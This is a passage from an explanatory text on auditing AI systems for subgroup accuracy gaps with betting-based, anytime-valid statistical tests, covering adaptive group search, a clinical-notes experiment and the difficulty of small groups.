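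*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) combines the search for poorly served groups with the test. At each step, the auditor uses past results to choose a group where it suspects low accuracy, draws a fresh response from that group and bets that the response will be wrong. The result updates the wealth. The null hypothesis is that every group with at least 5% of requests meets a minimum accuracy, so the bets remain fair however the auditor chooses among those groups, and the test needs no correction for the number of possible groups.

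One experiment tested this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The required minimum accuracy was 83%. The auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned from the content of the queries to sample the weak ones more often. In another experiment, with science questions, an auditor that was given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations.

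This method compares each group with a fixed standard, so a group with harder tasks could trigger an alarm without any unequal treatment. A monitor of quality gaps could instead draw a fresh matched pair for the chosen group and use the two-group bet. If no group has a gap, every such bet is fair. But because the wealth may come from bets on several groups, an alarm would show only that at least one of them has a gap, and identifying which would take a further test.

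Whether an audit raises an alarm depends heavily on how well it searches for weaknesses. In experiments by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, systems with a real weakness often passed audits that used a poor search strategy.

Very small groups remain difficult for every method. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that they add statistical uncertainty and recommends hypothesis tests over simple estimates. A group with 20 responses and a true failure rate of 19% has about a one in six chance of an observed rate of 30% or more, so ranking groups by observed failure rate tends to put small groups at the top. A betting test avoids these false alarms but may be unable to detect a real gap. With stakes of at most 0.5, wealth can't reach 2,400 in fewer than 20 pairs, even if the target group's response is the only flawed one in every pair. A monitor who can't describe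 the group in a matched prompt can merge related small groups. This gives more data but dilutes a gap that affects only one of them.
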